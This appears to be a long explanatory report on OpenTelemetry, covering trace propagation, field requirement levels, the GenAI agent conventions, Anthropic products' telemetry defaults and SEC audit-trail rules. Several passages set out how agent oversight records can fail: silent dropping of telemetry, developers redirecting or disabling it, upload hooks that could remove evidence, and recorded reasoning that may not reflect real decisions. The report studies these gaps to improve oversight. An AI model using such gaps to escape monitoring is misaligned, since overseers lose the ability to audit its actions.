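OpenTelemetry splits its code into an API and an SDK. The API is the set of calls that a programmer writes, such as "start a span" or "set this field". The SDK acts on those calls by collecting the data, sampling it and sending it somewhere. If no SDK is installed, the calls do nothing and add almost no overhead.

This split suits people who write shared libraries. The maintainer of a database library can add the API calls without forcing telemetry on anybody, and the company that runs the application decides whether to install an SDK and where to send the data. Google's *OpenTelemetry's First Release Candidates* (2020) pointed out that code written against the API would also work with any other SDK that implemented it.

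The API therefore has to stay very stable. Young gives the example of an application that can no longer combine two libraries because one depends on version 1 of OpenTelemetry and the other on version 2. He says the project "doesn't really get any take-backs", which makes its decisions slow. In October 2026 OpenTelemetry loosened its rules slightly, allowing SDKs and instrumentation libraries to change their behaviour when a security fix requires it.

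Even with a good API, somebody has to write the calls, but automatic instrumentation removes much of that work. For a Java program, an operator attaches a helper at startup, and the helper inserts the calls into common web and database libraries as they load. (Engineers call this helper an "agent", an older use of the word, unrelated to AI.) OpenTelemetry's *Introducing the Ecosystem Explorer Project* counts over 240 automatic instrumentations for Java alone. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reported in July that Linux users could set up automatic instrumentation with one command. In October, OpenTelemetry released version 1.0 of a tool that observes running Linux programs through the operating system, without changing their source code.

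Automatic instrumentation captures what all users of a library have in common. In an airline's booking system, it would record the address of each request, how long it took and whether it succeeded. It would not record whether the fare was refundable, because a general web library has no field for fares. A developer at the airline would have to add that field by hand, but would not need a central body's approval. OpenTelemetry advises companies to start private names with their own internet domain, as in `com.example.fare.refundable`, which prevents clashes in the same way as syslog's enterprise numbers.

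The OpenTelemetry Protocol (OTLP) is the project's common method for sending telemetry. Once a program sends OTLP, its owner can switch to another vendor that accepts it by changing an address in a configuration file. Michele Mancioppi of the monitoring company Dash0, quoted by CNCF (2026), says vendors used to compete on who had the best telemetry and now compete on who does the most with telemetry everybody has.

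Older programs do not send OTLP, and many never will, so the project provides the Collector, a program that sits between applications and storage. It has receivers for many formats, including syslog, processors that change or filter the data, and exporters that send the results on. OTLP programs push their data out, while Prometheus, a popular metrics system, reads metrics from each program at intervals. youngju.dev's *OpenTelemetry 2026 Deep Dive* (2026) explains that the Collector can read metrics from programs in the same way and can also present its own data for Prometheus to read. A company can therefore adopt OpenTelemetry without changing its old software, just as firewall makers could put CEF inside ordinary syslog messages.

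The Collector also adds a point where data can be lost. The central scenario in *OpenTelemetry Collector*, an engineer's essay on running one, is a Collector that runs short of memory during an incident and silently drops spans when people most need them.

### Carrying an identifier between programs

A trace only works if every program puts the same identifier on its spans. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes web standards, defines two headers for passing it along. When the travel agent from the Lisbon example asks the airline to book a seat, the deployer's software could add these lines to the request:

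```
traceparent: 00-7c1e0b5a94d24f3e8a6d2b90f15c3e77-b3a9d4401f6e28c5-01
tracestate: exampleco=p3x9
```

The first header has four parts:

- `00` is the version of the format.
- The next 32 characters identify the trace and stay the same for the whole trip.
- The following 16 identify the span that made the call, here "airline: book seat".
- `01` means that the caller may have recorded this trace. `00` would mean that sampling had left it out.

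The second header is optional and holds notes for particular monitoring systems, each labelled with the system's name.

The airline's web server reads `traceparent` and starts its own span, with `b3a9d4401f6e28c5` as the parent. If it then calls a seat-inventory service, it sends a new header with the same trace identifier and its own span's identifier in place of the deployer's. Each program stores only its own spans, and these identifiers later link them into one tree.

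Suppose an old program between the web server and the inventory service discards headers it does not recognise. The inventory service receives no `traceparent`, so it generates a new trace identifier. Its spans may be complete and accurate, but a search for the original identifier will not find them. OpsPilot's *Observability Gap Detection with OpenTelemetry* describes such a service as visible in isolation but disconnected from the trace, and ranks this among the most common hidden gaps. An investigator could try to match the records by time, but a busy airline handles many bookings in the same second.

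An orphan span results when the header arrives intact but the parent span it names never reaches storage, perhaps because a program crashed before sending it or sampling removed it. The investigator can see that a step is missing from the trace but not what happened in it.

Passing the identifier along is also difficult inside a single program. Young calls it the trickiest part of OpenTelemetry in every language, because a program may hand work from one thread (a sequence of instructions that runs alongside others) to another, and the identifier has to go with it. Some programs also start others without sending a web request, so they have no header to use. In September 2026 OpenTelemetry (2026) was still asking for help in stabilising a method for programs that start one another through a command line. *Observability in 2026* notes that older headers called B3 remain in use, so two programs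 may both support tracing and still fail to connect their traces.

Tracing requests between companies is harder still. The W3C standard lets a receiver discard an incoming identifier and start a new trace, a reasonable precaution because anyone can put anything in a header. If the airline does this, its trace begins only when the request reaches its own systems. If it keeps the identifier, the airline and the deployer still store their spans separately, but a regulator with access to both sets could match them exactly. The four companies in the Lisbon case could not otherwise offer this. The identifier only labels the request, however, and does not show which AI agent made it or who ran that agent.

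### Four levels of requirement

OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions are its agreed names and meanings for fields. They give each field one of four requirement levels, which OpenTelemetry's *Attribute requirement levels* defines. All the examples here come from web requests:

| Level | What the instrumentation does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Required | Always fills in the field; users cannot switch it off | `http.request.method`, such as GET or POST |
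| Conditionally required | Must fill in the field whenever a stated condition holds | `http.route`, the matching address pattern, if the web framework provides one |
| Recommended | Fills in the field by default if it is readily available; may let users switch it off | `user_agent.original`, the client's description of itself, on the server's spans |
| Opt-in | Leaves the field out unless the user asks for it | `http.request.body.size`, the size of the request |

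The developer lmolkova (2022) wrote in the discussion of the original proposal that telemetry is "mostly fine" without a recommended field but loses a lot of quality without a conditionally required one.

Some missing fields are easier to interpret than a dash in syslog because OpenTelemetry states the conditions under which they are required. For instance, a span that includes a network protocol version must also include the protocol's name unless the protocol is HTTP. If a correctly written library records a version but no name, the protocol was HTTP. A missing `http.route` is less clear, since the framework may have had no route available or the library's author may have forgotten the field, but the reader can look up the framework to find out which.

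The levels depend heavily on how easy a field is to collect. A convention can make a field required only if an absolute majority of libraries can fill it in efficiently and without creating security problems. Opt-in is for fields that take a lot of resources to obtain or might expose private information. This is sensible for people running web servers, but investigators often need private information. The traveller's instruction to the agent would be a natural candidate for opt-in, so most deployers' records would lack it unless they changed a setting.

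The requirement levels also apply to instrumentation libraries, not to the companies that use them. OpenTelemetry counts an implementation as compliant if it meets every "MUST" in the specification. A company can install a compliant library and then write a Collector rule that deletes the required fields before storage, and neither the company nor the library's author will have violated the requirement levels.

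### Renaming the HTTP fields

By 2023 many companies relied on OpenTelemetry's fields for HTTP, the protocol that carries web requests, although the project still classed them as experimental. A working group planned to finish them quickly. OpenTelemetry's *Final push to HTTP semantic convention stability* announced three meetings a week for six weeks, starting on 30 January. The names became stable in November, and the group had changed a lot of them:

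| Old name | New name |
|---|---|
| `http.method` | `http.request.method` |
| `http.status_code` | `http.response.status_code` |
| `http.url` | `url.full` |
| `http.target` | `url.path` and `url.query` |
| `net.peer.name` (caller's side) | `server.address` |
| `net.host.name` (server's side) | `server.address` |
| `http.server.duration`, in milliseconds | `http.server.request.duration`, in seconds |

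The changes had good reasons behind them. OpenTelemetry's *HTTP semantic conventions declared stable* explains that many of them aligned names with a vocabulary from Elastic, which makes search and monitoring software. The caller and the server had also recorded the server's address under different names, so anyone comparing their records had to match the two. Both now use `server.address`. The switch to seconds followed the practice in Prometheus.

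But a renamed field can stop an alert from working without producing an error. For example, an alert might warn an engineer when more than 1% of responses have an `http.status_code` of 500 or above, which indicates a server fault. If new records lack that field after an upgrade, the alert counts zero faults and doesn't fire, even while the site is failing. The change of unit from milliseconds to seconds is just as dangerous. If an engineer updates the field name in an alert for responses slower than 500 milliseconds but forgets to change the number, the alert will fire only when a response takes more than 500 seconds.

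OpenTelemetry dealt with this through an environment variable, a setting that a program reads when it starts. The variable is called `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN`, and OpenTelemetry's *HTTP semantic convention stability migration* gives three choices:

- If the user does not set it, the library keeps emitting the old names.
- With `http/dup`, the library emits both sets of names.
- With `http`, it emits only the new ones.

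A user could thus upgrade the software first and change the names later. With `http/dup`, a failed request would carry the same value twice:

```
http.status_code = 503
http.response.status_code = 503
```

Old and new alerts both work on this record, so engineers can convert alerts one at a time and then switch to `http`. Library maintainers had to support the existing major version, at least with security patches, for six months after it began emitting both sets of names. The next major version could drop the old names and the variable.

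The duplicate fields take up extra storage, but the larger burden was the time people spent on the migration. Honeycomb's *Migrate to Stabilized OpenTelemetry HTTP Semantic Conventions* identifies 17 renamed fields and advises customers to check their alerts, service targets, dashboards, saved queries, calculated fields and Collector settings. Honeycomb sells a monitoring service, yet its guide's introduction wrongly gives the new status-code field as `http.request.status_code`. Splunk's *Migration guide for OpenTelemetry Java 2.x metrics* likewise tells customers to convert their custom dashboards and alerts.

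Honeycomb's list also includes sampling rules, which can do more lasting damage than alerts when they break. A company might keep every trace with a server fault and only 1% of the rest. If its rule looks for `http.status_code` and that field no longer exists, the company will keep only 1% of the traces with faults too. An engineer can repair a dashboard later but can't recover the discarded traces.

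The move was also uneven across languages. According to Honeycomb's compatibility table, Java's automatic instrumentation offered the variable from version 1.27.0 and emitted only the new names from 2.0.0. One Ruby library added the variable in August 2025 (hannahramadan, 2025), almost two years after the names became stable. A company that used several languages could therefore have old names in some services and new names in others for years. Honeycomb suggests Collector rules that copy each value to whichever name is missing, but copying isn't always enough. The old `http.target` has to be split at the question mark to produce the two new fields, and the new `http.request.method` replaces any unusual method with `_OTHER`.

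Stored records have the same problem, since nobody renames fields in old archives. Someone who searches five years of data has to look for both the old and new names. OpenTelemetry does let a record include the address of a schema file that lists the name changes between versions. An experimental component of the Collector can use that file to translate the names.

The project has since repeated the method for databases, where `db.system` became `db.system.name` in 2025. ClickHouse's *OpenTelemetry semantic conventions* notes that the maintainers made these breaking changes just before declaring the names stable, because only stable names come with a guarantee. The rule is fair, but users had already built alerts on the experimental HTTP names because for years there were no others. Allman kept an awkward syntax in Sendmail to spare a few hundred early users a change, and he regretted it.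 OpenTelemetry made its change late, when it had far more users, and the transition was manageable mainly because libraries could emit the old and new names at once.

### How many people use it

CNCF announced on 21 May 2026 that OpenTelemetry had reached "graduated" status, the foundation's highest level of maturity. More than 12,000 people from over 2,800 companies had contributed to the project by then. Of the foundation's 240 or so projects, only Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, was more active. Over the previous twelve months, developers and their automated systems had downloaded the JavaScript API more than 1.36 billion times and the Python API more than 1.3 billion times. CNCF names Bloomberg, Capital One and Anthropic among the project's users.

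These numbers are impressive for a voluntary standard, but the download figures show little about the telemetry itself. They count the API package, which does nothing without an SDK. Many libraries include it, so a developer may download it without knowing. Automated build systems may also download the package again for every build. A program that does send telemetry may still leave out every recommended field.

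CNCF's graduation criteria cover production use, governance, community health, security, stable APIs and documentation. They assess the project and did not require CNCF to sample the data the project's users send, so graduation does not settle this either.

Users can find it hard to learn what OpenTelemetry instrumentation will produce. OpenTelemetry's *Introducing the Ecosystem Explorer Project* reports that 65% of respondents to an earlier survey wanted examples of this output, and acknowledges that existing documentation might not show them what to expect.

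### Evidence of poor telemetry

In the talk *There's a Lot of Bad Telemetry Out There*, long-standing contributors Gomez Blanco and Paixão Kröhling describe common faults. In one case, a server answers a request quickly but leaves a background task running. The instrumentation automatically attaches the task to the request's trace, so the trace looks far longer than the customer's wait. The speakers recommend starting a separate trace for the task and linking the two. In another, automated checks that a service is still running fill storage with traces that are nearly all successful and of little value. These checks appear under so many names that they are awkward to filter. The speakers also mention leaked personal data and messaging spans that don't follow the semantic conventions.

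The Instrumentation Score project tries to put a number on such problems. OllyGarden, Paixão Kröhling's company, started it, and so has a commercial interest in people worrying about bad telemetry, but the rules are public. Each rule is a yes-or-no test with a weight that depends on its importance. Instrumentation Score calculates the result like this:

```
score = 100 × (total weight of rules passed) / (total weight of rules tested)
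```

A score of 90 or more is "excellent", and anything below 50 is "poor".

Wert, in *OpenTelemetry Data Quality Insights with the Instrumentation Score and Elastic*, applied some of the rules, plus a few of his own, to the OpenTelemetry Demo, a sample online shop that the project maintains to show off its software. The demo scored 35 and failed 7 of the 11 rules, though Wert had expected a score close to 100. About a fifth of the traces from the shop's front end contained orphan spans. Around 99% of the front end's entry spans had unique details in their names, such as a session number, which makes similar requests hard to group.

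The score makes the system look somewhat worse than it is. Every individual service scored higher than the whole shop, because a rule broken by any one service counts as broken for the entire system. If three services each broke a different one of four equally weighted rules, each service would score 75, but the system would score 25. A single orphan span in a million traces also lowers the score as much as orphan spans in half of them. Wert suggested taking the extent of each fault into account. The result also comes from one demonstration shop, so it may not represent real companies. Still, orphan spans in a fifth of the front end's traces are a serious fault, and the people who maintained this system knew the standard well.

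A company could easily get a good score without good telemetry. One of the project's example rules requires each service to have a name that is not empty. As written, it would accept `unknown_service`, the placeholder that OpenTelemetry's own SDKs use when nobody has chosen a name. A service can also avoid failing a tracing rule by sending no traces. Wert's test for orphan spans did not apply to 19 of the shop's services, some of which may have sent none.

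The score has not yet become a common measure. The project's page lists 12 contributors and no official releases. Its founders hoped all monitoring vendors would adopt the score, but Grafana Labs' *How to measure and improve instrumentation quality for better full-stack observability* describes a separate score based on Grafana's own checks.

OpenTelemetry's checking tool, Weaver, compares telemetry with written definitions. OpenTelemetry's *Observability by Design* advises developers to treat telemetry "like a public API", meaning they should not change it carelessly between releases. A team can load the official semantic conventions into Weaver, add its own fields and use the tool to detect breaking changes before they reach users. For example, an airline could add a `com.example.fare.refundable` field and require it on every booking.

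Weaver can also check a running program. According to OpenTelemetry's *Weaver Live Check*, it takes in sample telemetry, compares each item with the definitions and reports its findings. The talk *Telemetry that matches your model, verified live* recommends that developers include this check in their automated tests before each release. OpenTelemetry's *We broke the OTel demo* reports that the demonstration shop has since adopted Weaver.

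This is close to a conformance test, but companies run it on themselves, choose the samples and keep the results. They can use Weaver to detect that a booking span lacks a fare condition, but not to check whether "refundable" was true or to examine a span that the program never sent. In November 2026 OpenTelemetry published a post about that last problem, noting that a dashboard looks equally empty whether nothing has happened or a system has stopped reporting.

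## OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI agents

Weaver can check telemetry only against defined fields, and OpenTelemetry's fields for web requests and databases do not cover AI agents. In April 2024 the project formed a working group for generative AI (GenAI). Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) recounts that the group started with calls to language models, covering which model was called, how long the call took and how many tokens it used. (Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write, and suppliers charge for them.) The group later added agents, tools and the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

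### The Lisbon trip in OpenTelemetry's format

The conventions divide an agent's work into a few types of span. An `invoke_agent` span covers the whole task, a `chat` span covers one call to a conversational model, and an `execute_tool` span covers one use of a tool. With the default settings, the booking from the Lisbon example would look roughly like this:

```
invoke_agent trip-booker            0.0–41.2 s
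  chat example-model                0.1–6.0 s
  execute_tool search_fares         6.1–16.1 s   error.type: timeout
  execute_tool search_fares        16.2–18.9 s
  chat example-model               19.0–27.5 s
  execute_tool book_seat           27.6–31.0 s
  execute_tool reserve_room        31.1–35.4 s
  execute_tool charge_card         35.5–40.8 s
```

The OpenTelemetry trace includes the order, the timing and the failed search, but not the prices that appear in the deployer's own trace. OpenTelemetry treats a price as part of a tool's arguments or result, which libraries leave out unless the user asks for them.

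OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers model calls and tools, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers agents. In April 2026 they gave the main fields these requirement levels:

| Level | `invoke_agent` | `chat` | `execute_tool` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required | Operation, provider | Operation, provider | Operation |
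| Conditionally required | Type of error; agent's name, identifier, version and description; conversation identifier; model requested | Type of error; conversation identifier; model requested | Type of error |
| Recommended | Model that answered; token counts; why the model stopped | Same as for `invoke_agent` | Tool's name, type and description; call identifier |
| Opt-in | System instructions; messages in and out; list of available tools | Same as for `invoke_agent` | Arguments; result |

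A successful `execute_tool` span could meet OpenTelemetry's conventions with just one field, recording that the agent used a tool. The tool's name was only recommended, though version 1.41 began requiring it in the span's title.

Most fields that identify an agent are required only "when available" or "if applicable". A deployer that never gave its agent a version number can therefore omit the version, but an outsider who sees no version can't tell whether the agent never had one or the library failed to record it. A dash in a syslog field is ambiguous in the same way.

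Required fields can also be wrong. The provider field names the model's supplier as far as the library can determine it, and OpenTelemetry warns that the actual supplier may be different. Many companies offer models through an interface that imitates OpenAI's, so a program may use OpenAI's library to reach another company's model, and the field may then name OpenAI. The model's name and the server's address can help identify the actual supplier. An investigator would also want to know which model answered, since a request for `gpt-4o` might go to a particular dated version, but the field for this is only recommended.

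A trace can also omit whole steps. Application code often runs tools directly, and automatic instrumentation may not record those calls. OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add those spans by hand, but if they don't, nothing in the trace shows that a call is missing.

### Why prompts and results are off by default

With the opt-in fields switched on, the booking step might contain this:

```
gen_ai.operation.name       = execute_tool
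gen_ai.tool.name            = book_seat
gen_ai.tool.call.id         = call_81f2
gen_ai.tool.call.arguments  = {"fare": "LIGHT", "price_eur": 240}
gen_ai.tool.call.result     = {"booking": "K7QXPD", "refundable": false}
```

The last line would show whether the agent bought a refundable ticket, if the airline's reply included the fare conditions. The traveller's request for a fare she could cancel would be in `gen_ai.input.messages`, which is also opt-in. An investigator needs both fields to compare her request with the purchase.

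OpenTelemetry gives three reasons for leaving out this text: it takes up a lot of storage, it may be subject to regulation, and a company may want different people to have access to operational data and user data. These are good reasons. Engineers investigating a slow airline search don't need to read the traveller's messages, and including them in a trace would expose them to everyone with access to the monitoring system.

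The conventions offer two ways to keep the text. A library can put it directly in the span, which OpenTelemetry suggests mainly for testing or for systems whose storage meets privacy rules. Or the deployer can store it elsewhere, with its own access controls, and put a reference to it in the span. OpenTelemetry recommends the second way for busy or sensitive production systems, and it suits the tiered access that Chan and colleagues proposed. An engineer could see the trace, and an investigator with a demonstrated need could also get the messages.

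Separate storage can also preserve text that sampling would discard. OpenTelemetry recommends that libraries call the deployer's upload code whether or not sampling keeps the span, so a company that keeps one trace in twenty could still keep the text of every run. But the upload code can change the messages before storing them, so a company could use it to remove evidence as well as card numbers. In April 2026, the conventions also lacked a common way to write the reference from a span to the stored text, and that part of the document was still marked "TODO", so an auditor would have to learn each company's method.

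The setup instructions that engineers copy may matter as much as the official default. Coralogix, a monitoring vendor, provides an example for tracing calls to Anthropic's models that includes a line turning on content capture. Anyone who pastes the whole example will record prompts, perhaps without having decided to.

Recorded messages may still not explain why an agent made a choice. Version 1.41 added a count of reasoning tokens, but the count does not show what the reasoning was. Even when a model writes out its reasoning, the text may not reflect how it reached its decision, so investigators should not treat recorded reasoning as a full or reliable account of why an agent acted.

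### Five releases of changes

Greptime, which sells a database for telemetry, lists changes to the GenAI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41:

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 1.37 | Whole chat histories replace one event per message; `gen_ai.provider.name` replaces `gen_ai.system` |
| 1.38 | An event for quality scores; a field for the tools available to a model |
| 1.39 | Conventions for MCP |
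| 1.40 | A span for document retrieval; counts of cached tokens |
| 1.41 | Tool names in span titles; counts of reasoning tokens; a span for fixed workflows; separate treatment of remote and local agents |

Up to version 1.36, a library that captured content emitted a separate event for each message. An application usually sends the model the whole conversation again at every call, so the same messages were recorded repeatedly. If the first call contains one message and each later call contains two more than the one before, ten calls produce 1 + 3 + 5 + … + 19 = 100 events. Greptime says such events were painful to search and match up. Version 1.37 puts the messages for each call into one field, so ten calls need ten such fields. The total amount of text is about the same, but a reader can see everything the model received in one place.

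The MCP conventions address a break in the trace that can occur when an agent sends a request through an MCP client to the server that runs the tool. The client and server start separate traces unless both pass along the W3C header, which places the server's span beneath the client's. For the Lisbon trip, the header could connect the deployer's request to the airline's handling of it, but only if the airline offered its booking system through MCP, accepted the identifier and later shared its records. The conventions' fields include the session, the protocol version and the method called. When another library has already recorded the tool call, the MCP library adds its fields to that span rather than creating a duplicate.

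These changes took work to adopt. Updating OpenTelemetry's own Python library for OpenAI's service to version 1.37 of the conventions changed 23 files, adding 3,048 lines and removing 1,654, according to OpenTelemetry's *OpenAI v2 onboard onto semantic conventions 1.37.0*. Some of that was test code. The maintainers of every other library had to make the same kind of change.

### Old names stay the default

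OpenTelemetry recommends that libraries already using version 1.36 or earlier of its conventions not change what they emit by default (the wording is "SHOULD NOT"). Users who want the newer names have to set `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN`, the variable from the HTTP migration, to `gen_ai_latest_experimental`. The agent conventions are inconsistent about the cut-off for the default, giving version 1.36.0 in one line and 1.34.0 in another.

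The rule keeps renamed fields from breaking users' alerts. An engineer can upgrade a library to get a security fix without breaking a chart that groups costs by `gen_ai.system`. The group was also still changing the names, so moving everyone to each new version would have broken the same charts repeatedly.

This causes problems for people who read records from many companies. Two deployers can run the same up-to-date library and emit different fields because only one of them set the variable. A search for `gen_ai.provider.name` will then miss records from the deployer who didn't set it. During the HTTP migration, users could choose to emit both the old and new names, but the GenAI setting only lets them replace the old names with the new ones.

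Some projects emit both sets of names anyway. Drupal's *Align ai_observability OTel emission to GenAI semantic conventions*, a plan for the web publishing system's AI monitoring module, adds OpenTelemetry's names alongside the module's existing ones and leaves removing the old names to the next major version. The code OpenTelemetry generates for programmers helps people translate old records by keeping retired names and marking each with its replacement.

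### A separate repository

In May 2026 OpenTelemetry created a separate repository for the GenAI conventions so that the GenAI group could change and version its work independently of the fields for databases, web requests and everything else. The repository had 123 open issues before the end of the month. Wang (2026) explains in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the move took effect in June with version 1.42.0 of the main conventions. The old pages now carry a notice that the conventions have moved.

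When Wang checked on 21 August 2026, the new repository had no official release, and the conventions still had "Development" status, so names and structures could change. In June, the repository's front page had "TODO" in place of the schema file's address, so software had no official list of name changes for translating between releases.

The lack of a release matters more to a regulator or a customer than to an engineer, because a contract should name a fixed version, such as "version 1.41", rather than whatever the repository contains on the day of an incident. Wang, whose employer sells a product that exports these records, advises buyers who depend on a particular version to check which fields a product emits.

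The working group is moving quickly for a standards body, and freezing bad names early would be a mistake. But OpenTelemetry's experience with HTTP suggests that waiting also causes problems.

### What Anthropic's products record

Anthropic's Claude Code, an agent for writing software, can export logs, metrics and traces through OpenTelemetry. *Monitoring* explains that the export is off until a user or administrator enables it, and that traces need a second switch because they are in beta. By default, a trace gives the length of the user's prompt but replaces the text with `<REDACTED>`. If the agent runs a command, the trace may show that it started with a familiar program such as `git`, but exporting the full command requires another setting. A further setting exports the entire conversation.

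Claude Code's spans mostly use private names. A tool call appears as `claude_code.tool` instead of the standard `execute_tool`, and a model call appears as `claude_code.llm_request`. Some fields are standard, including the requested model and the tool call's identifier. The provider appears under `gen_ai.system`, a name that version 1.37 of the conventions replaced. Any monitoring product that accepts OTLP can store these traces, but a query for `execute_tool` spans would find none of Claude Code's tool calls.

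The Agent SDK lets other developers build their own agents on Claude Code's software. Anthropic says that, by default, if the program cannot reach the place that stores the telemetry, the agent keeps working and the program discards the records without reporting an error, though a developer can turn on error messages. This default suits operators much better than auditors, since someone building an audit trail would probably want the agent to stop when its records can't be stored. The program also loses any unsent records if something kills it suddenly.

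An employer may want records that its developers cannot disable. Claude Code lets administrators impose settings centrally, but before version 2.1.217, a developer could redirect one type of telemetry away from the employer's collector. Newer versions block that when the administrator has fixed the destination. A developer can still switch off a type of telemetry unless the administrator has also locked the setting that selects how to export it, which a company might overlook.

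Anthropic's defaults also differ between products. Anthropic's *Configure a custom OpenTelemetry collector* covers Claude in Excel, PowerPoint, Word and Outlook. Once a business customer sets up its own collector, these products send that collector a full audit trail, including prompts, tool inputs and outputs, and document references. The customer has explicitly asked for the audit trail and controls where it goes, which answers most objections to capturing content.

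In October 2026 Anthropic extended trace export to its developer platform as a public beta. Developers can send traces from direct calls to Claude, agents that Anthropic hosts and its software development kits to the monitoring tools they already use (Smith, 2026, *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*). Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* describes an interface that also lets customers fetch records of its agents' sessions, in OpenTelemetry's format.

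All of these features deliver records to the customer who runs or buys the agent. They don't give a regulator, an airline or the traveller access, though the customer could pass the records on.

Agents may make instrumentation easier to write. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports a trial in which AI agents inspect a software framework, propose how to instrument it and write the code. Weaver then checks the telemetry, and engineers review both the plan and the result. This could bring the conventions to frameworks whose maintainers would not otherwise have time to add them. The human review matters because Weaver cannot detect a type of tool call that the agents overlooked.

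### OpenInference and OpenLLMetry

Other projects named these fields before OpenTelemetry did. OpenInference, from the monitoring company Arize AI, and OpenLLMetry, from Traceloop, both add their own AI vocabularies to OpenTelemetry's traces. OpenInference gives each span a kind, such as `LLM`, `TOOL` or `AGENT`, and records the model as `llm.model_name`. OpenTelemetry records the kind through `gen_ai.operation.name` and the model through `gen_ai.request.model`, so comparing records in the two formats requires a translation table.

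OpenLLMetry has gone furthest towards adopting OpenTelemetry's vocabulary. It replaces its old names with OpenTelemetry's, and according to its migration guide, users need to update any queries, alerts and Collector rules that depend on the old ones. The projects now fit together closely enough that Coralogix's example uses Traceloop's setting to capture content and OpenTelemetry's variable to select the latest field names.

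This convergence resembles the merger of OpenTracing and OpenCensus, though the organisations remain separate. A smaller project can give up its own names while keeping its users and software. The remaining differences are awkward for outsiders because archives still contain the old names after the software changes.

### Where the conventions fall short for oversight

The traveller's complaint raises questions that the standard fields for agents and tools answer only in part:

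| Question | Nearest standard field | What it leaves unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Did a person approve the purchase? | None | Whether the agent asked anybody, who answered and what they saw |
| Which firm is responsible for the agent? | Provider; agent's name | The provider supplies the model, and the deployer can choose any name for the agent |
| Which agent started this one? | The span's position in the trace | The answer is lost if the trace breaks or the parent span is missing |
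| What was the agent allowed to do? | List of available tools (opt-in) | Whether it had permission to use the payment tool for this purchase |
| Did the 500-euro limit apply? | Type of error | Whether a check ran and passed, and what the limit was |

The last two rows are easy to misread. A list of tools shows what an agent was able to call, which may be much more than its user authorised. The conventions do record one limit, the maximum number of tokens in a model's reply, but it is not a spending limit. If a monitor blocked a payment, the tool's span could carry a custom error such as `spending_limit`. The standard fields would look the same whether a monitor allowed the payment or there was no monitor.

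Sub-agents are the best covered of the five, because traces can already nest one task inside another. This works only when the monitoring software receives their activity. LangChain's *Trace Claude Managed Agents* warns that its tracing for agents hosted by Anthropic records only a session's top-level events, because sub-agent activity arrives through a separate stream that it does not yet support. A reader who didn't know this could mistake the trace for a complete record.

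Defenders of the conventions can reasonably reply that the working group wrote them for operators, who already know which company they work for and what they allowed their agents to do. Anyone who needs to record more can add attributes, such as `com.example.fare.refundable`. OpenTelemetry's own conventions for particular suppliers, including OpenAI, extend the general ones in a similar way.

Anthropic's products show that such extensions are practical. When Claude Code has to wait for permission to use a tool, it can record how long it waited, whether the answer was `accept` or `reject`, and where the decision came from. It also gives each sub-agent an identifier and, if another sub-agent started it, includes the parent's identifier. Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes a similar record for Cowork, another of its agents, which distinguishes actions the user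 approved or rejected from those that went ahead under existing permissions. This helps an investigator tell whether somebody approved an action at the time or an earlier setting allowed it.

Relying on extensions has limits, and user identity is one example. In an application built on Claude Code's software, the identity fields describe the credential the application uses to call Anthropic. If the Lisbon deployer served thousands of travellers with one credential, every record would identify the deployer's service rather than the individual traveller. Anthropic tells developers how to attach a user's identity to each request, but they have to do it themselves.

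Private fields also bring back the problem of translation. Another company might record an approval as `human_ok = true`, and a third might count an automatic permission as an approval. OpenTelemetry's working group can add shared fields, though, as it did for MCP within a few years of starting. Approvals seem a likely candidate, because operators want to know why a run spent ten minutes waiting for an answer. A field for the responsible firm has a weaker commercial case, since an operator gains little from recording its own name for others to read.

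## Securities firms: message archives and the Consolidated Audit Trail

A company gains little from keeping evidence for other people to use, so governments sometimes require it. US stockbrokers have had to keep records since the 1930s. Their main regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), requires each firm to archive its own trades and messages. In 2012 it told the stock exchanges to build a shared database of orders, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT).

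### What a broker must keep

SEC Rule 17a-4 governs the archives. The government's online text, eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, sets different minimum periods for different records:

| Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| Daily records of purchases and sales | Six years |
| Business messages sent and received, including internal memos | Three years |
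| Terms of a customer's account | Six years after the account closes |
| Articles of incorporation and minute books | The life of the firm |

A securities firm must keep every message "relating to its business as such", a phrase the rule does not define. The rule makes no exception for particular devices or apps, so the firm must keep a business text from a trader's own phone just as it must keep a business email from the office.

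Brokers could keep these records electronically from 1997, but only in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase, known as WORM ("write once, read many") storage. The SEC (2022) said it had meant the rule to be neutral about technology but had been thinking of optical disks, the usual medium at the time. A firm that wanted to use anything else had to give 90 days' notice. In 2003 the SEC accepted systems that combined hardware and software to block changes, and in 2019 it accepted software alone.

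The storage requirement left many firms with two sets of records. Their working systems changed with every transaction, while the WORM system held snapshots that were hard to search. When examiners asked for records, firms generally took them from the working system. The SEC acknowledged that its staff typically asked for the WORM copy only if they suspected that someone had altered a record. In 2017, trade associations had petitioned for a change, complaining that firms were paying for storage that served only to satisfy the rule.

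The locked copies may have discouraged tampering even though examiners seldom opened them. But how rarely they were opened suggests that firms could get the same protection more cheaply from the systems they already used.

### From locked storage to a recoverable original

The 2022 amendment gave brokers a second option, available from 2023. They can keep a record in an ordinary, editable system if that system also keeps an audit trail of every change and deletion. The trail has to show when each one happened and, where applicable, who made it, and it has to let the firm recreate the original record.

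Suppose a broker buys shares for one client, the price rises during the day, and an employee reassigns the profitable trade to a favoured client. If the firm had already made the first version its official record, the trail might contain:

```
09:41:07  created    buy 1,000 shares for client 88     user 204
16:20:33  modified   client 88 changed to client 31     user 117
```

The working record now lists client 31, but an examiner can recover the original version and ask user 117 to explain the change. Under WORM storage, the examiner would find the original in the locked copy.

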